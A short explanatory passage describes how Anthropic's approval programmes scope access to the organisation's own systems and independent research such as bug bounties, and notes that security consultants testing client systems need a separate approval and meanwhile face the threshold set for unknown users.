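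These programmes leave out some legitimate users. By default, Anthropic approves people only for work on their own organisation's systems and for independent research such as bug bounties. A consultant who tests clients' systems needs a second approval, and approval for one organisation doesn't carry over to another. Until the second approval arrives, the consultant is subject to the threshold designed for users Anthropic doesn't know.
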